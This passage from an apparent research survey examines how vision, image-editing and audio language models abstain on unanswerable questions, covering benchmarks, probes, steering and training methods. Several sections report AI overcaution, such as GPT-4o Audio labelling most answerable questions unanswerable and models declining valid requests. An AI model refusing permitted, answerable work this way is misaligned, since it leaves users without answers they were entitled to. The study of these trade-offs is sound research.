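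The prompts probably account for some of the difference, since Asadi and colleagues gave no warning. The question format may matter too, because MM-AQA's science questions come with answer options and its document questions don't. A model can often pick a plausible option without the picture, as GPT-5.1 did on MMMU-Pro, but it can't easily guess a sales figure from a missing page. Removing the options from the masked science questions would show how much of the low abstention rate comes from the format.

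Sonnet did much better on rewritten questions (78.5%) than on masked pictures (26.2%). It may abstain badly whenever the fault is in the image, which would fit abstention learned mainly from text, or it may have trouble only with damaged pictures. Results for two of the four kinds of rewriting could help separate these explanations, because those questions ask about something the picture doesn't show, so the model has to use the picture to detect the fault. Madhusudhan and colleagues don't report the four kinds separately. If Sonnet did as well on those two as on questions that are impossible on their face, its difficulty would be with damaged pictures rather than images in general.

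## Training models to abstain on images and how far it spreads

Training can teach a vision-language model to abstain on questions about images, but in the clearest test it helped only a little with other kinds of unanswerable question. He and Chen trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open model, on questions about ordinary photographs. On new questions of the same kind, the share it correctly chose to answer or decline rose from 57% to 86%. That share rose by only about four points on one dataset and five on another, both built in different ways by other researchers.

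### Asking a question and asking whether it has an answer

He and Chen's dataset, VAD-R, has 1,852 questions about unedited photographs, half of them unanswerable. In most of these, the relevant detail is too small to make out or something hides it. For example, one question is about the number on a distant, out-of-focus blue billboard. A question's wording often reveals that it has no answer, so He and Chen trained a probe on the questions without the pictures and kept roughly the third that were hardest for the probe. On the 300 test questions, probes that saw only the question or only the picture did no better than chance, so a model has to compare the question with the picture.

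Eleven models received each test question in two versions. In the direct version, the model got only the image and the question. In the judging version, the model had to reply "yes" or "no" to whether a viewer could reliably answer the question from the image. The table shows five of the models.

| Model | Unanswerable, declined when asked directly | Unanswerable, judged unanswerable | Answerable, judged answerable |
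|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 13.3% | 68.0% | 81.3% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 22.0% | 86.0% | 93.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 11.9% | 89.4% | 90.1% |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 22.5% | 96.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14.6% | 98.7% | 38.4% |

The gap between the first two columns averaged 67 points for the eight open models and 79 for the three commercial ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 has one of the largest gaps, but it also judged most of the answerable questions unanswerable, so its tendency to say "no" explains much of the gap. GPT-5.4-mini and Qwen3.8-27B are better evidence because they judged about nine in ten of both the answerable and unanswerable questions correctly, yet rarely declined when simply asked the question.

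Counting was the hardest case. When asked directly, no untrained model declined more than 13% of the unanswerable counting questions. Qwen2.5-VL-3B declined two thirds of the unanswerable questions about where something was, though there were only 24 of these. A model can always produce a number, but it has to find an object before it can say where the object is.

Instructions that permit abstention also help, as warnings did on MM-AQA. Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026), in *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, compared several such instructions on 900 questions from MoHoBench, a benchmark of questions that can't be answered from a picture. Each question depends on context outside the picture, has a false premise, asks for a subjective or philosophical judgement, or describes its subject too vaguely. With no instruction, the three models declined to answer between 14% and 35% of the questions.

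An instruction to decline when the image holds too little evidence raised those rates by 19 to 45 points. None of the questions were harmful, and an instruction to decline harmful requests changed the rates by between −2 and +13 points. A vague instruction to decline any request that "should not be answered" raised them by 18 to 41 points without mentioning evidence. For the smallest model, InternVL3-2B, this vague instruction had a larger effect than the one about evidence. Much of the effect of these instructions may therefore come from making the model more willing to decline.

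The position of the instruction mattered too. Moving the instruction about evidence from before the question to after it lowered the rate by about 8 points in two InternVL3 models and raised it by 15 points in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Across all the instructions, this move alone changed 14% to 24% of responses from answering to declining or the reverse.

### Signals inside the models

To find out what a model registers before it answers, He and Chen took its activations at the last piece of the prompt. Let *d* be the average activation for answerable training questions minus the average for unanswerable ones, scaled to length one. With *c* the midpoint between the two averages and σ the spread of the training scores, a question with activation *h* gets the score

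*z* = (*h* − *c*) · *d* / σ,

which is positive on the answerable side.

They then computed *d* from the judging prompts, recentred the activations from the direct prompts much as Xiao and colleagues did between languages, and applied *d* to them. In the 3B model, this separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an AUROC of 90, compared with 92 for the judging prompts. In the 7B model, both figures were about 94. The models therefore carry nearly as much information about answerability when the prompt doesn't ask about it. This is stronger evidence than a probe on most earlier benchmarks could give, because the labels in VAD-R can't be predicted from the picture or the question alone.

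Suresh and colleagues looked for a direction that changes behaviour. They averaged a model's activations on questions it had declined, subtracted the average for questions it had answered, and called the difference *v*. While the model processed a new question and wrote its response, they shifted its activations by a fixed amount in that direction:

*h*′ = *h* + α*v* / ‖*v*‖.

This raised abstention in all 21 combinations of model and instruction, by 1 to 15 points. A random direction and one built from shuffled labels produced no clear increase. With the intervention applied, the models declined none of 704 requests to describe a picture, so it didn't make them decline everything.

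*v* was derived only from unanswerable questions, so it can't have come from a contrast between questions with and without answers. It more likely reflects how readily the model declines, or how easily it detects that evidence is missing. This places *v* closer to the decision to decline than He and Chen's direction, which is closer to the signal of whether a question can be answered. Both studies used Qwen2.5-VL-7B, so the two directions could be compared in one model, including whether steering along He and Chen's direction makes the model decline only unanswerable questions.

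### Training the decision

He and Chen first tried to train the 3B model so that its activations under a direct prompt scored as they would under a judging prompt. This improved its decisions by only 0.7 points over ordinary fine-tuning, apparently because the internal score can change without changing the words the model writes.

Their method, Rep2Act, makes the decision a word. The model has to write A (answerable) or U (unanswerable) before its reasoning and its reply, and training minimises

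ℒ = ℒ(words) + ℒ(probe) + 0.2 ℒ(margin) + ℒ(consistency).

The words term is the usual loss for predicting the training response. The probe term trains a small classifier on the model's later layers to predict A or U. The margin term is

max(0, 1 − *s*(*v*_A − *v*_U)),

where *v*_A and *v*_U are the scores the model gives the two letters, and *s* is +1 for an answerable question and −1 for an unanswerable one. If an unanswerable question gets scores of 2.0 for A and 1.6 for U, the loss is 1.4. It reaches zero once U leads by a full point.

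The consistency term discourages the model from writing U and then answering anyway. It penalises the model unless the correct reasoning and reply are clearly more probable after the right letter than after the wrong one. In use, Rep2Act averages the classifier's probability with the probability of the written letter and uses the result to choose which letter the reply follows.

The training data combined 1,226 VAD-R questions with 3,406 from two other datasets. The added answerable questions all came from ScienceQA, a set of illustrated science questions, and the unanswerable ones from VizWiz, which contains photographs taken by blind people. A model could learn to tell these two sources apart by style, but He and Chen left the letters in these examples out of the loss, which limits the problem.

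After training with the full method, the 3B model answered 87% of the answerable test questions and declined 86% of the unanswerable ones. When it was fine-tuned on short replies without reasoning, it declined only 28% of the unanswerable ones. The model made the right decision on 57% of all questions before training, 77% after fine-tuning with the decision letter but without the special losses, and 86% with the full method. About two thirds of the gain therefore came from ordinary fine-tuning with an explicit decision.

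Suresh and colleagues compared four standard techniques, each with 10,000 training examples. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate example responses, DPO and SimPO are forms of preference training, and ORPO combines supervised fine-tuning with preference training. The table shows how often each model declined MoHoBench questions about new pictures with no instruction. The figure in brackets is the share of responses that used the language of declining but also attempted an answer.

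| Training | InternVL3-2B | InternVL3-8B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9% (1.8%) | 26.6% (1.6%) | 34.7% (2.4%) |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 87.7% (27.9%) | 90.3% (17.1%) | 94.9% (17.7%) |
| ORPO | 83.9% (33.2%) | 87.3% (13.4%) | 94.2% (22.3%) |
| DPO | 40.4% (2.1%) | 31.1% (1.0%) | 88.7% (24.1%) |
| SimPO | 20.0% (2.8%) | 27.7% (1.7%) | 38.9% (2.6%) |

The two techniques that imitate example responses had large effects on every model, while DPO changed one model greatly and another very little. He and Chen's consistency term targets the mixed responses. In their own tests, adding it raised the share of responses that matched the letter from 89% to 99%.

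These rates show that abstention carried over to new pictures within the same four categories of question. But MoHoBench has no answerable questions, so it can't test whether the models learned when to abstain. As a control, Suresh and colleagues asked the trained models to explain what was in each of the 176 test pictures, and none declined. Accuracy on 650 MMMU questions changed by at most 2.2 points. However, a model that declined every specific question about a photograph could still explain what was in it, and MMMU's exam questions look quite different from MoHoBench's.

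### The reason given for declining

A model can decline correctly and still give the wrong reason. Suresh and colleagues had another language model classify the models' explanations for declining as missing evidence, safety or no clear reason. When an instruction about evidence came before the question, the models cited missing evidence in 77% to 86% of the cases where they declined. After supervised fine-tuning, they almost always did. They gave safety reasons only when the instruction was about harmful requests, and then in at most 2.4% of responses.

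However, the evidence label also covers false premises, unclear references and judgements that a picture can't support, and the sorting doesn't check which of these applies. A model would therefore get credit even if it gave blur as the reason for abstaining on a sharp photograph.

He and Chen checked whether models gave the correct specific reason for not answering. They tested an existing method, LVLM-LP, which uses a probe to decide whether a question is answerable. If it isn't, the method starts the model's reply with "Sorry, this question is unanswerable, because" and lets the model finish. With the 3B model, the method made the right decision on 81% of the questions. But only 26% of its responses had the right content, meaning a correct answer or a correct account of what was missing, compared with 30% for the model on its own. Asked about the blurred billboard, it said there was no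 blue billboard in the image.

This matters to the person asking, who can take another photograph from closer up if told that the sign is too blurred, but may stop looking if told that there is no sign. It also matters for measuring transfer, since a probe can supply the correct decision even when the model hasn't identified the problem.

### New kinds of unanswerable question

He and Chen also tested the trained 3B model on two datasets it was not trained on. TUBench has questions about screenshots of code, geometry diagrams, tables and photographs. UNK-VQA has photographs or questions that its makers altered, for example by masking an object. The table gives the model's share of correct decisions without special instructions, before and after training, and the AUROC of its answerability score after training.

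| Test | Before training | After training | AUROC after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAD-R, new questions | 56.7% | 86.3% | 93.0 |
| TUBench | 53.3% | 56.8% | 57.2 |
| UNK-VQA | 50.6% | 55.4% | 57.7 |

About 54% of the UNK-VQA questions are unanswerable, so a model that declined every question would do nearly as well as the trained one. These figures don't support He and Chen's conclusion that Rep2Act "generalizes effectively".

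They rely mainly on another test, with TUBench's official prompts. Training raised the model's average F1 from 29.6 to 53.3, slightly above GPT-4o's 52.2. F1 here combines the share of unanswerable questions a model declines with the share of its refusals that are correct. But a model that declined every TUBench question would have an average F1 of about 65, higher than any model in the comparison. Accuracy is a fairer measure, and it rose from 59.2% to 64.9%, compared with 66.7% for GPT-4o.

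The gain was also uneven. Accuracy rose by 16.5 points on tables, where blank cells can reveal the label, and by 4 to 6 points on code and geometry. It fell by 3 points on photographs, the part of TUBench closest to the training pictures.

The model seems to have carried over mainly a greater readiness to decline. The drop in AUROC from 93 to about 57 suggests that the signal it learned to use in VAD-R, where details are mostly too small or hidden, is of little use for detecting a missing premise in a geometry problem. Datta and colleagues' English-trained probe failed in Urdu in much the same way. Training a probe on each new dataset would show whether a usable signal exists there, provided the probe could not rely on shortcuts in the dataset.

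### Correct answers lost

Abstention training can also damage what a model already does well. Zhang (2026), in *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers*, measured this by tracking individual answers. If *L* is the share of answerable questions that a model got right before abstention training and wrong after it, and *F* the share that went from wrong to right, then

change in accuracy = *F* − *L*.

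A small change in accuracy can therefore hide many losses. Every method started from the same copy of Qwen2.5-VL-3B, which Zhang had already fine-tuned to answer multiple-choice questions from the benchmark by Miyai and colleagues. Each question included a "none of the above" option, and choosing it counted as abstaining. The table shows results on 5,052 unanswerable and 5,626 answerable test questions.

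| Method | Unanswerable questions declined | Correct answers lost | Errors repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 54.6% | – | – |
| Probe, cutoff set for no losses | 61.9% | 0 | 0 |
| Probe, cutoff set for losses up to 0.5% | 74.1% | 8 | 0 |
| Probe, default cutoff | 92.2% | 298 | 0 |
| CLIP-UP | 64.7% | 62 | 41 |
| Fine-tuning on abstention examples | 87.5% | 140 | 33 |

CLIP-UP, which gives the model a learned signal of how well the picture matches the text, lowered accuracy by only 0.4 points. But the model lost 62 correct answers, including 17 of the 57 gained in earlier fine-tuning, so recently learned answers appear to be the most easily lost.

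The probe is part of Zhang's own method, ReFrain, which leaves the model unchanged. When the probe's score for a question falls below a cutoff, ReFrain replaces the model's answer with "none of the above". It can't correct a wrong answer to an answerable question, but the developer can decide how many correct answers to risk replacing by setting the cutoff.

For the strictest setting, Zhang chose the highest cutoff that kept every correct answer in a separate set of 183 groups of images. A new group can lose a correct answer only if that answer scores lower than every correct answer in the 183. If the new group comes from the same source as the others, each of the 184 groups is equally likely to contain the lowest-scoring correct answer, so the chance of a loss is at most 1 in 184, or about 0.5%. This limit may not hold for other kinds of images.

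Fine-tuning produced about 1,660 more correct abstentions than the starting model but lost a net 107 correct answers. The probe with the 0.5% setting produced about 980 more and lost 8. A developer of a medical system might accept the larger loss from fine-tuning, while one whose users depend on answers the model already gets right would probably prefer the probe.

Zhang then froze the models and cutoffs and tested them on AI2D, a collection of science diagrams not used earlier in the work. The starting model declined about 22% of the unanswerable questions, the probe with the 0.5% setting declined 66%, and the fine-tuned model declined 71%. On 912 answerable questions, the probe lost no correct answers. Fine-tuning lost four but corrected five wrong ones, so its extra abstentions did not reduce the total number of correct answers on AI2D.

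Abstention transferred much better here than in He and Chen's test of the same base model. Zhang's test changed the pictures but kept the multiple-choice format and the explicit way to decline, while He and Chen's changed what made a question unanswerable. Abstention may carry over to new pictures more easily than to new reasons for abstaining. Clues in the text may also have made Zhang's test easier, since He and Chen's text-only probe detected deleted right answers and irrelevant options in this benchmark with at least 98% accuracy, though it did no better than chance when the fault was a wrong picture.

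### Declining to draw

Some models now produce images as well as read them, so they can also mishandle an impossible request by generating an image instead of declining. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Abstention in Unified Multimodal Models*, tested whether such models decline impossible edits. An edit is impossible if no image could satisfy all its conditions, including that the rest of the picture stays the same. An example is a request for a new coating on the rear spoiler of a car that has no spoiler.

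Their benchmark has 1,050 pairs, each with one possible and one impossible request. In six of the seven categories, both requests concern the same photograph and only the instruction differs. In the seventh, both requests give the same instruction to draw a path through a maze, but in the impossible version a wall blocks the only route. A model that looks only for suspicious wording can't pass the maze test.

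Under a strict definition, a model abstains only if it says that the request is impossible and produces no image. Several models always produce an image, so Shi and colleagues also counted a written refusal followed by a picture. Even so, none of the eight models declined more than 1.7% of the impossible requests. Skill at editing wasn't enough to make a model decline. UniREdit-BAGEL, the best editor, completed 68.4% of the possible edits but declined only 0.4% of the impossible ones. It solved about half of the solvable mazes and declined none of the blocked ones.

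In five models, at least 96.8% of the responses to impossible requests went ahead without mentioning the problem in their written reasoning. Asked to dry out the third pond from the left in a picture with one pond, a model might plan the edit as if there were three, or dry out the only one without comment. This seems to differ from He and Chen's result, where models could often tell whether a question was answerable when asked directly. But Shi and colleagues' finding covers only what the models wrote, and a probe might still detect a signal that didn't appear in the reasoning.

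Reminding the models that they may decline worked very unevenly. BAGEL, a weaker editor, went from declining no impossible requests to declining 55%, while UniREdit-BAGEL, a version of it trained for editing, reached only 5.2%. That training may have made the model less willing to decline, as image training seems to do in some vision-language models. Editing accuracy fell by about two points in BAGEL and hardly at all in UniREdit-BAGEL, but it doesn't reveal every false abstention, because declining an edit that the model would have botched doesn't lower the score. Having a separate vision-language model read the request first didn't produce reliable abstention either, and it made the edits worse.

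Shi and colleagues' training method, VisTA, uses pairs of possible and impossible requests. The model learns to explain whether a request can be met, then use that explanation to decide whether to draw, in the same order as Rep2Act's letter and reply. BAGEL trained this way declined 93.0% of the impossible requests without a reminder and only 0.8% of the possible ones. It completed 74.3% of the possible edits, more than any of the eight other models. Paired examples can therefore teach abstention without a loss of skill. Because VisTA trains directly on drawing requests, its success isn't evidence that abstention learned from answering questions carries over to drawing.

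### Effects on text

Abstention training on images could change how a model handles text, because it can alter the language model that processes both. Rep2Act adjusts the attention layers through small added matrices, and the techniques Suresh and colleagues compared also change the model's weights. ReFrain can't have this effect, since it only replaces answers after the model produces them.

Neither He and Chen nor Suresh and colleagues tested their trained models on questions without pictures. He and Chen did test three standard sets of image questions, and accuracy changed by at most 0.64 points. That rules out a general tendency to decline image questions, but the result doesn't cover text-only questions.

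The missing experiment would be simple to run. A researcher could give the 3B model answerable and unanswerable questions about English passages before and after Rep2Act training, with no further changes. The training helped little on TUBench and UNK-VQA, so the passages should include both faults like those in VAD-R, such as a witness who stood too far away to read a number plate, and unrelated faults. If the model improved only on the first kind, it would have learned something about insufficient detail that applies to both pictures and words. If it declined more questions of every kind, including the answerable ones, only its readiness to decline would have carried over to text.

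## Unanswerable questions about audio

Most audio language models that name a sound correctly will still pick a wrong answer when the right one is missing from the options. Prompting reduces this error, and training can too. In *Towards Reliable Large Audio Language Model*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a model to say "I don't know" about one kind of audio, and the behavior partly carried over to other kinds. Evidence that abstention carries over from text to audio is weaker, because it comes from prompting models that were already trained.

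### How an audio language model takes in sound

An audio language model resembles a vision-language model, with an audio encoder in place of the image encoder. In *Teaching Audio-Aware Large Language Models What Does Not Hear*, Kuan and Lee (2025) built a simple one by using a small adapter to connect the encoder from Whisper, a speech recognition model, to the language model Llama 3.1.

If the dog owner sends a recording of the vet's instructions and asks how much prednisone to give, the answer depends only on what the vet said, so a transcript would work just as well. A text model that can detect when the dog's weight is missing from written instructions should also detect when it is missing from a transcript. But a transcript wouldn't help if she asked whether the vet sounded doubtful, what music was playing or whether the cough in the background was the dog's. Abstention learned from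 text should therefore carry over most easily to questions about what someone said.

Speech models may make a rough transcript internally. *Interleaved Speech Language Models Latently Work In Text* (2026) found that the written words can be decoded from the models' activations before the models produce speech. But *Geometric Alignment without Functional Equivalence* (2026) reports that speech models answer the same questions less accurately from speech than from text, so a model that represents speech much like text internally may still respond to it differently.

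### When the right option is missing

Kuan and Lee (2026), in *AQUA-Bench*, altered multiple-choice questions about animal sounds, musical instruments and human noises such as coughs. They also altered questions from MMAU, a broader benchmark that includes speech. Their three cases resemble those that Miyai and colleagues used for images:

- The right option is missing. A dog barks, and the model has to name the animal from cat, bird, lion, frog and "None of the above".
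- The options are of the wrong kind. A violin plays, and the choices for the instrument are happy, sad, surprised and angry, plus "None of the above".
- The question is unrelated to the audio. A dog barks, and the question asks what colour it is.

A model's response to an altered question counts only if it answered the original correctly. The table gives scores for animal sounds, as percentages.

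| Model | Original questions | Right option missing | Options of the wrong kind | Unrelated question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 91.9 | 23.6 | 78.0 | 25.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 96.4 | 20.5 | 83.6 | 86.5 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 77.5 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| BALSa-MA | 96.4 | 74.9 | 90.2 | 79.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.8 | 55.3 | 82.0 | 64.6 |
| GPT-4o Audio | 86.1 | 51.0 | 86.1 | 80.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni, step by step | 96.4 | 59.1 | 91.6 | 89.6 |
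| Audio Flamingo 3, step by step | 77.5 | 31.9 | 35.8 | 35.1 |

A model can detect two of the three faults without listening, because "happy" is never the name of an instrument and no recording reveals a dog's colour. Only the missing option requires the model to compare the sound with the choices, and most models in the table did worst on that fault. This would be consistent with models rejecting badly formed questions as they would in text but rarely using the recording to decide whether to abstain.

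The scores cover only sounds that the model had already identified, so failure to recognize the sounds can't explain the results. Not every model declines even when the text alone shows that a question is unanswerable. Audio Flamingo 3 almost never declined in any of the three cases. A more capable model isn't necessarily better at declining, since Gemini 2.5 Pro scored below the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash on 10 of the 12 unanswerable sets.

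BALSa-MA, which did best when the right option was missing, is Kuan and Lee's own model. Their scoring rule can also give weak models high scores. LTU, an older model, scored 61.1% on animal sounds with the right option missing, ahead of GPT-4o Audio. But it had answered only 5% of the original questions correctly, and its scores are consistent with a set of only 18 questions.

Every model improved when told to choose "None of the above" if no listed answer was right. Asking a model to reason first about whether the question was answerable also helped (see the last two rows of the table). Kuan and Lee conclude that the models have a latent ability to recognise unanswerable questions but default to picking an option. That is plausible, but the published scores on the original questions are the same with and without step-by-step reasoning, and the option to decline seems to appear only in the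 altered versions. The gains could therefore partly reflect a greater tendency to decline any question. *HalluAudio* (2026), a benchmark that tested 12 audio models, separately measures how often a model declines valid questions.

### Declining too much

*AHELM* (2025), a broad evaluation of 14 audio models and three systems that give a transcript to GPT-4o, clearly shows false abstention. One of its tests, CoRe-Bench, uses synthetic conversations among two to five speakers. Most questions are about something the listener has to infer, such as the first speaker's favourite kind of music. The researchers replaced 208 of the 2,290 questions with irrelevant ones, such as one about a holiday in an enchanted village where people dress up as animals.

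As on TUBench, F1 combines recall (the share of unanswerable questions that a model labels unanswerable) with precision (the share of those labels that are correct):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The researchers sampled up to 1,000 questions per test, and the published recall figures are consistent with a sample containing 92 unanswerable questions. The last column of the table gives an estimate, based on those numbers, of how often each system wrongly labelled an answerable question as unanswerable.

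| System | Recall | Precision | F1 | Answerable questions labelled unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash (002) | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.74 | 5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.95 | 0.52 | 0.67 | 9% |
| GPT-4o mini Audio | 0.82 | 0.17 | 0.28 | 41% |
| GPT-4o Audio (December 2024) | 0.89 | 0.12 | 0.21 | 65% |
| GPT-4o Transcribe, then GPT-4o | 0.99 | 0.14 | 0.24 | 62% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 11% |
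| A model that always says "unanswerable" | 1.00 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 100% |

The December version of GPT-4o Audio identified 82 of the 92 unanswerable questions (a recall of 0.89) but also labelled about 593 of the 908 answerable ones unanswerable. Only 82 of its roughly 675 "unanswerable" labels were right, a precision of 0.12. The October version had higher recall (0.97) and almost the same precision (0.13).

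If the 17 systems were ranked by recall alone, the three that read transcripts would come first, and Gemini 1.5 Flash, which has the highest F1, would look no better than GPT-4o Audio. F1 also has a weakness, because it gives Qwen2-Audio, which rarely labels a question unanswerable, the same score as the transcript system, which does so most of the time.

High recall on this test is not impressive, because the irrelevant questions are long and strange. A model can probably recognise many of them from their wording without listening to the conversation.

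GPT-4o was about equally overcautious when it read a transcript of the conversation and when its audio version listened to the conversation. The overcaution therefore doesn't seem to come mainly from mishearing, and it may have carried over from text. But OpenAI reveals little about how it trained these models, so it may instead have trained each one separately to be cautious. The transcripts also don't identify the speakers, so the transcript system has more reason than the audio model to abstain on a question about the second speaker's favourite food.

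### The same passage, heard and read

*Can Speech LLMs Recognize When Audio Evidence Is Insufficient?* (Nesterenko, Doronicheva and colleagues, 2026) compared audio input with transcripts more directly. The researchers gave two systems the same written questions about spoken passages. Qwen2-Audio processed the recording itself, while Whisper transcribed it for Qwen2.5-7B, a text model. The researchers trained neither system, but used a hint prompt to instruct both to reply with a fixed sentence if the recording didn't contain the information.

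The first test used synthetic speech and unanswerable questions written by a language model. With the hint, Qwen2-Audio answered 17.5% of the unanswerable questions and declined 61.7% of the answerable ones, compared with 2.5% and 6.7% for the transcript system. Reading a transcript therefore seemed to make good abstention possible.

That advantage disappeared when people read the passages aloud and the questions came from SQuAD 2.0, whose unanswerable questions were written by people to look answerable. The table shows how often each system declined to answer when given the hint.

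| System | Unanswerable questions declined | Answerable questions declined |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio, listening | 30.2% | 0.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, reading the transcript | 32.3% | 11.3% |

Nesterenko and colleagues conclude that the hint makes a system abstain indiscriminately because the model can't tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones. Their first test supports this for Qwen2-Audio, but the results on human recordings do not. On those recordings, Qwen2-Audio missed most unanswerable questions but almost never declined an answerable one, and it separated the two kinds better than the system that read a transcript.

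To find out why the results had changed, the researchers tested both systems on 214 of the SQuAD questions, using synthetic and human recordings of the same passages. Qwen2-Audio answered 78.6% of the unanswerable questions with synthetic speech and 72.2% with human speech, a difference that was not statistically significant. The transcript system answered 11.1% with synthetic speech and 65.9% with human speech. The researchers attribute this increase to transcription, which is easier with synthetic speech.

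Transcription errors lowered the text model's accuracy on answerable questions, but they less clearly explain why it answered so many more unanswerable ones. Whisper wrote "Ontario" for "Monterey", for instance, and a wrong name doesn't usually add the information needed to answer a question. Giving Qwen2.5-7B the original written passages would show how well it abstains on clean text. The existing comparison changes both the language model and the input, so it can't measure how much of one model's behaviour on text carries over to audio. CoRe-Bench also uses synthetic speech, so its transcript systems may do worse with real conversations.

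With synthetic speech and the hint, Qwen2-Audio answered far more of the unanswerable questions from SQuAD than of the machine-written ones. The two tests also used different passages, so the wording of the questions may not explain the whole gap.

Nesterenko and colleagues then trained a probe on Qwen2-Audio's activations before it replied, to predict which unanswerable questions it would answer anyway. The best of 16 versions reached an AUROC of 77 out of 100. Semantic entropy, which measures how much the meaning varies across repeated answers, scored 51, close to chance. Repeated sampling did little to predict these errors because the model made the same choice between answering and declining in all ten attempts on 92% of the questions.

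The probe worked best at the end of the prompt, after the model had read the question. Probes on the average activation over the recording performed close to chance or below it. The useful signal seems to appear when the model combines the question with the recording. But the probe used only unanswerable questions, so it may detect how readily the model declines rather than whether the recording contains the answer. The result is also uncertain because the smaller of the two groups had only 25 of the 235 questions.

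### Training on sounds that are absent

A model that detects a dog where there is none can't reject a question about why the dog is barking. Kuan and Lee's earlier study addresses these false detections with a training method called LISTEN. The method starts with existing written descriptions of recordings, such as one of a woman talking nearby as water pours. From each description, Llama generates a list of absent sounds, such as a passing car, birdsong or a barking dog. The researchers then replace the description with the recording and train the adapter until Llama produces the same list from the audio.

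In the test, the model answered yes-or-no questions about whether a sound was present. The comparison model had the same amount of training data, all of it about sounds that were present.

| Measure | Present sounds only | Present and absent sounds |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 66.3% | 77.5% |
| F1 when the right answer is "yes" | 73.1 | 80.2 |
| F1 when the right answer is "no" | 55.2 | 74.0 |
| Share of "yes" replies | 74.8% | 63.4% |

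Training on absent sounds made the model say "no" more often, but it also improved the F1 score for "yes", so the model learned more than a bias toward "no". Accuracy on ordinary audio questions rose from 81.5% to 84.3%. The results depended heavily on which model wrote the training text. When Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote the lists instead of Llama, accuracy on the yes-or-no test was only 52.6%, even with absent sounds included. Kuan and Lee suggest that Llama learns best from text it wrote itself.

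Correctly saying that there is no car horn is an answer, not an abstention. LISTEN therefore improves the signal a model needs to reject a false premise, but it doesn't test whether the model would reject one. The method is still unusually well suited to carrying text habits over to audio, because it leaves Llama's weights unchanged and trains the adapter to make a recording work like a written description. Because the weights don't change, the method also can't damage how Llama abstains on text.

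### From one kind of audio to another

Models behave differently with speech, music and environmental sound. *MISHAP-Bench* (2026) tested ten audio models with false-premise questions. All ten gave the most unsupported answers about music and the fewest about speech, and they accepted false premises most often in music. But a low rate of unsupported answers can partly reflect general caution. Qwen2.5-Omni gave few unsupported answers about speech and sound, but it also abstained on roughly three quarters of the questions that tested knowledge.

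Ma and colleagues fine-tuned a separate copy of Qwen2-Audio to abstain on each of these types and tested it on the other two. They used 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMAU, about a third of each type. Before fine-tuning, the model answered each question five times. The training example kept the right answer only if all five answers were right, and otherwise "I don't know" replaced it. As a result, 62% to 65% of the examples had "I don't know" as the answer.

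They wanted a score that a model can't raise by abstaining at random. An existing measure of reliability fails this test. If a model gets half its answers right and withholds a fifth of them at random, its score rises from 0.50 to 0.56. They propose the Reliability Gain Index instead:

RGI = log(Δ_hum / Δ_con).

Δ_hum is the share of the questions the model got wrong before training that it no longer gets wrong, and Δ_con is the share of the questions it got right before training that it no longer gets right. An RGI above zero means that training removed a larger share of the wrong answers than of the right ones. All six combinations of training and test type had an RGI between 0.15 and 0.36.

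The index is also flawed because it counts answers that changed from wrong to right, or from right to wrong, along with real abstentions. The abstentions can be separated out using the published totals. Each cell in the next table gives the share of the model's originally wrong answers that it withheld, followed by the share of its originally right answers that it withheld. The first column shows the untrained model, which was instructed to output "IDK" if it didn't know the answer. The trained models had no such instruction.

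| Tested on | Hint prompt only | Trained on sound | Trained on music | Trained on speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 31% / 10% | – | 16% / 2% | 25% / 4% |
| Music | 19% / 8% | 37% / 17% | – | 17% / 9% |
| Speech | 16% / 13% | 21% / 8% | 17% / 9% | – |

Without training or a hint, the model never abstained. After training on another type of audio, it withheld wrong answers 1.8 to 6.6 times as often as right ones. This is good evidence that more than a general readiness to decline carried over. The result was weakest when the model was trained on music and tested on speech, where it withheld 28 of 164 wrong answers and 16 of 169 right ones.

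Training outperformed the hint, one extra sentence in the prompt, most clearly on speech, where the hint hardly separated right answers from wrong ones. On music, a model trained on speech did about as well as the untrained model with the hint.

Ma and colleagues call awareness of reliability a "meta ability" that transfers across types of audio, but their results support a narrower claim. They trained one model, and every test used multiple-choice questions from the same benchmark, so the tests varied the sounds but not the question format. Every question had a right answer, so the study covers knowledge gaps and listening mistakes but not recordings that lack the evidence needed to answer.

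The models also declined only 8% to 26% of questions about types of audio they had not trained on, compared with 35% to 57% for the type they had trained on. The higher figures apparently come from the same questions used in training. The study gives no results for new questions about the trained type, so it is unclear how much of the drop comes from changing the type of audio.

Ma and colleagues varied how strongly fine-tuning affected a model trained on speech, then tested it on sound and music. As they increased the strength, the model abstained more often but became worse at choosing when to, and its RGI eventually fell below zero.

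## Document questions and cases where language and input type both change

Researchers can give a model a document page as extracted text or as an image, which changes the input type but keeps the content almost the same. In a 2024 comparison, Claude 3 Opus declined 31% of the unanswerable questions when it got extracted text and 8% when it got page images, while the rates for two other models hardly changed. The researchers prompted these models but didn't train them, so the results don't directly test whether trained abstention carries over.

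### What a document can lack

Suppose the dog owner photographs the leaflet that came with the prednisone, which has a table of doses by weight. The model could lack the answer to her question for several reasons. She might ask about cats when the leaflet covers only dogs, or her app might send the model the page on storage instead of the one it needs. She might type the name of another drug that the leaflet mentions in passing, or a coffee stain might cover the row for her dog's weight. The model has to search the whole document to establish that a fact is absent, but it can detect a stain without reading the question.

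*MMLongBench-Doc* (Ma, Zang and colleagues, 2024) has 1,082 questions about 135 PDF documents, which average 47.5 pages. Annotators wrote or revised the questions and made 223 of them unanswerable, mostly by asking for facts that the document doesn't contain. One asks for the main colour of a university's campus bicycles, which the campus guide doesn't give. The researchers dropped 94 questions that GPT-4o answered correctly without the document.

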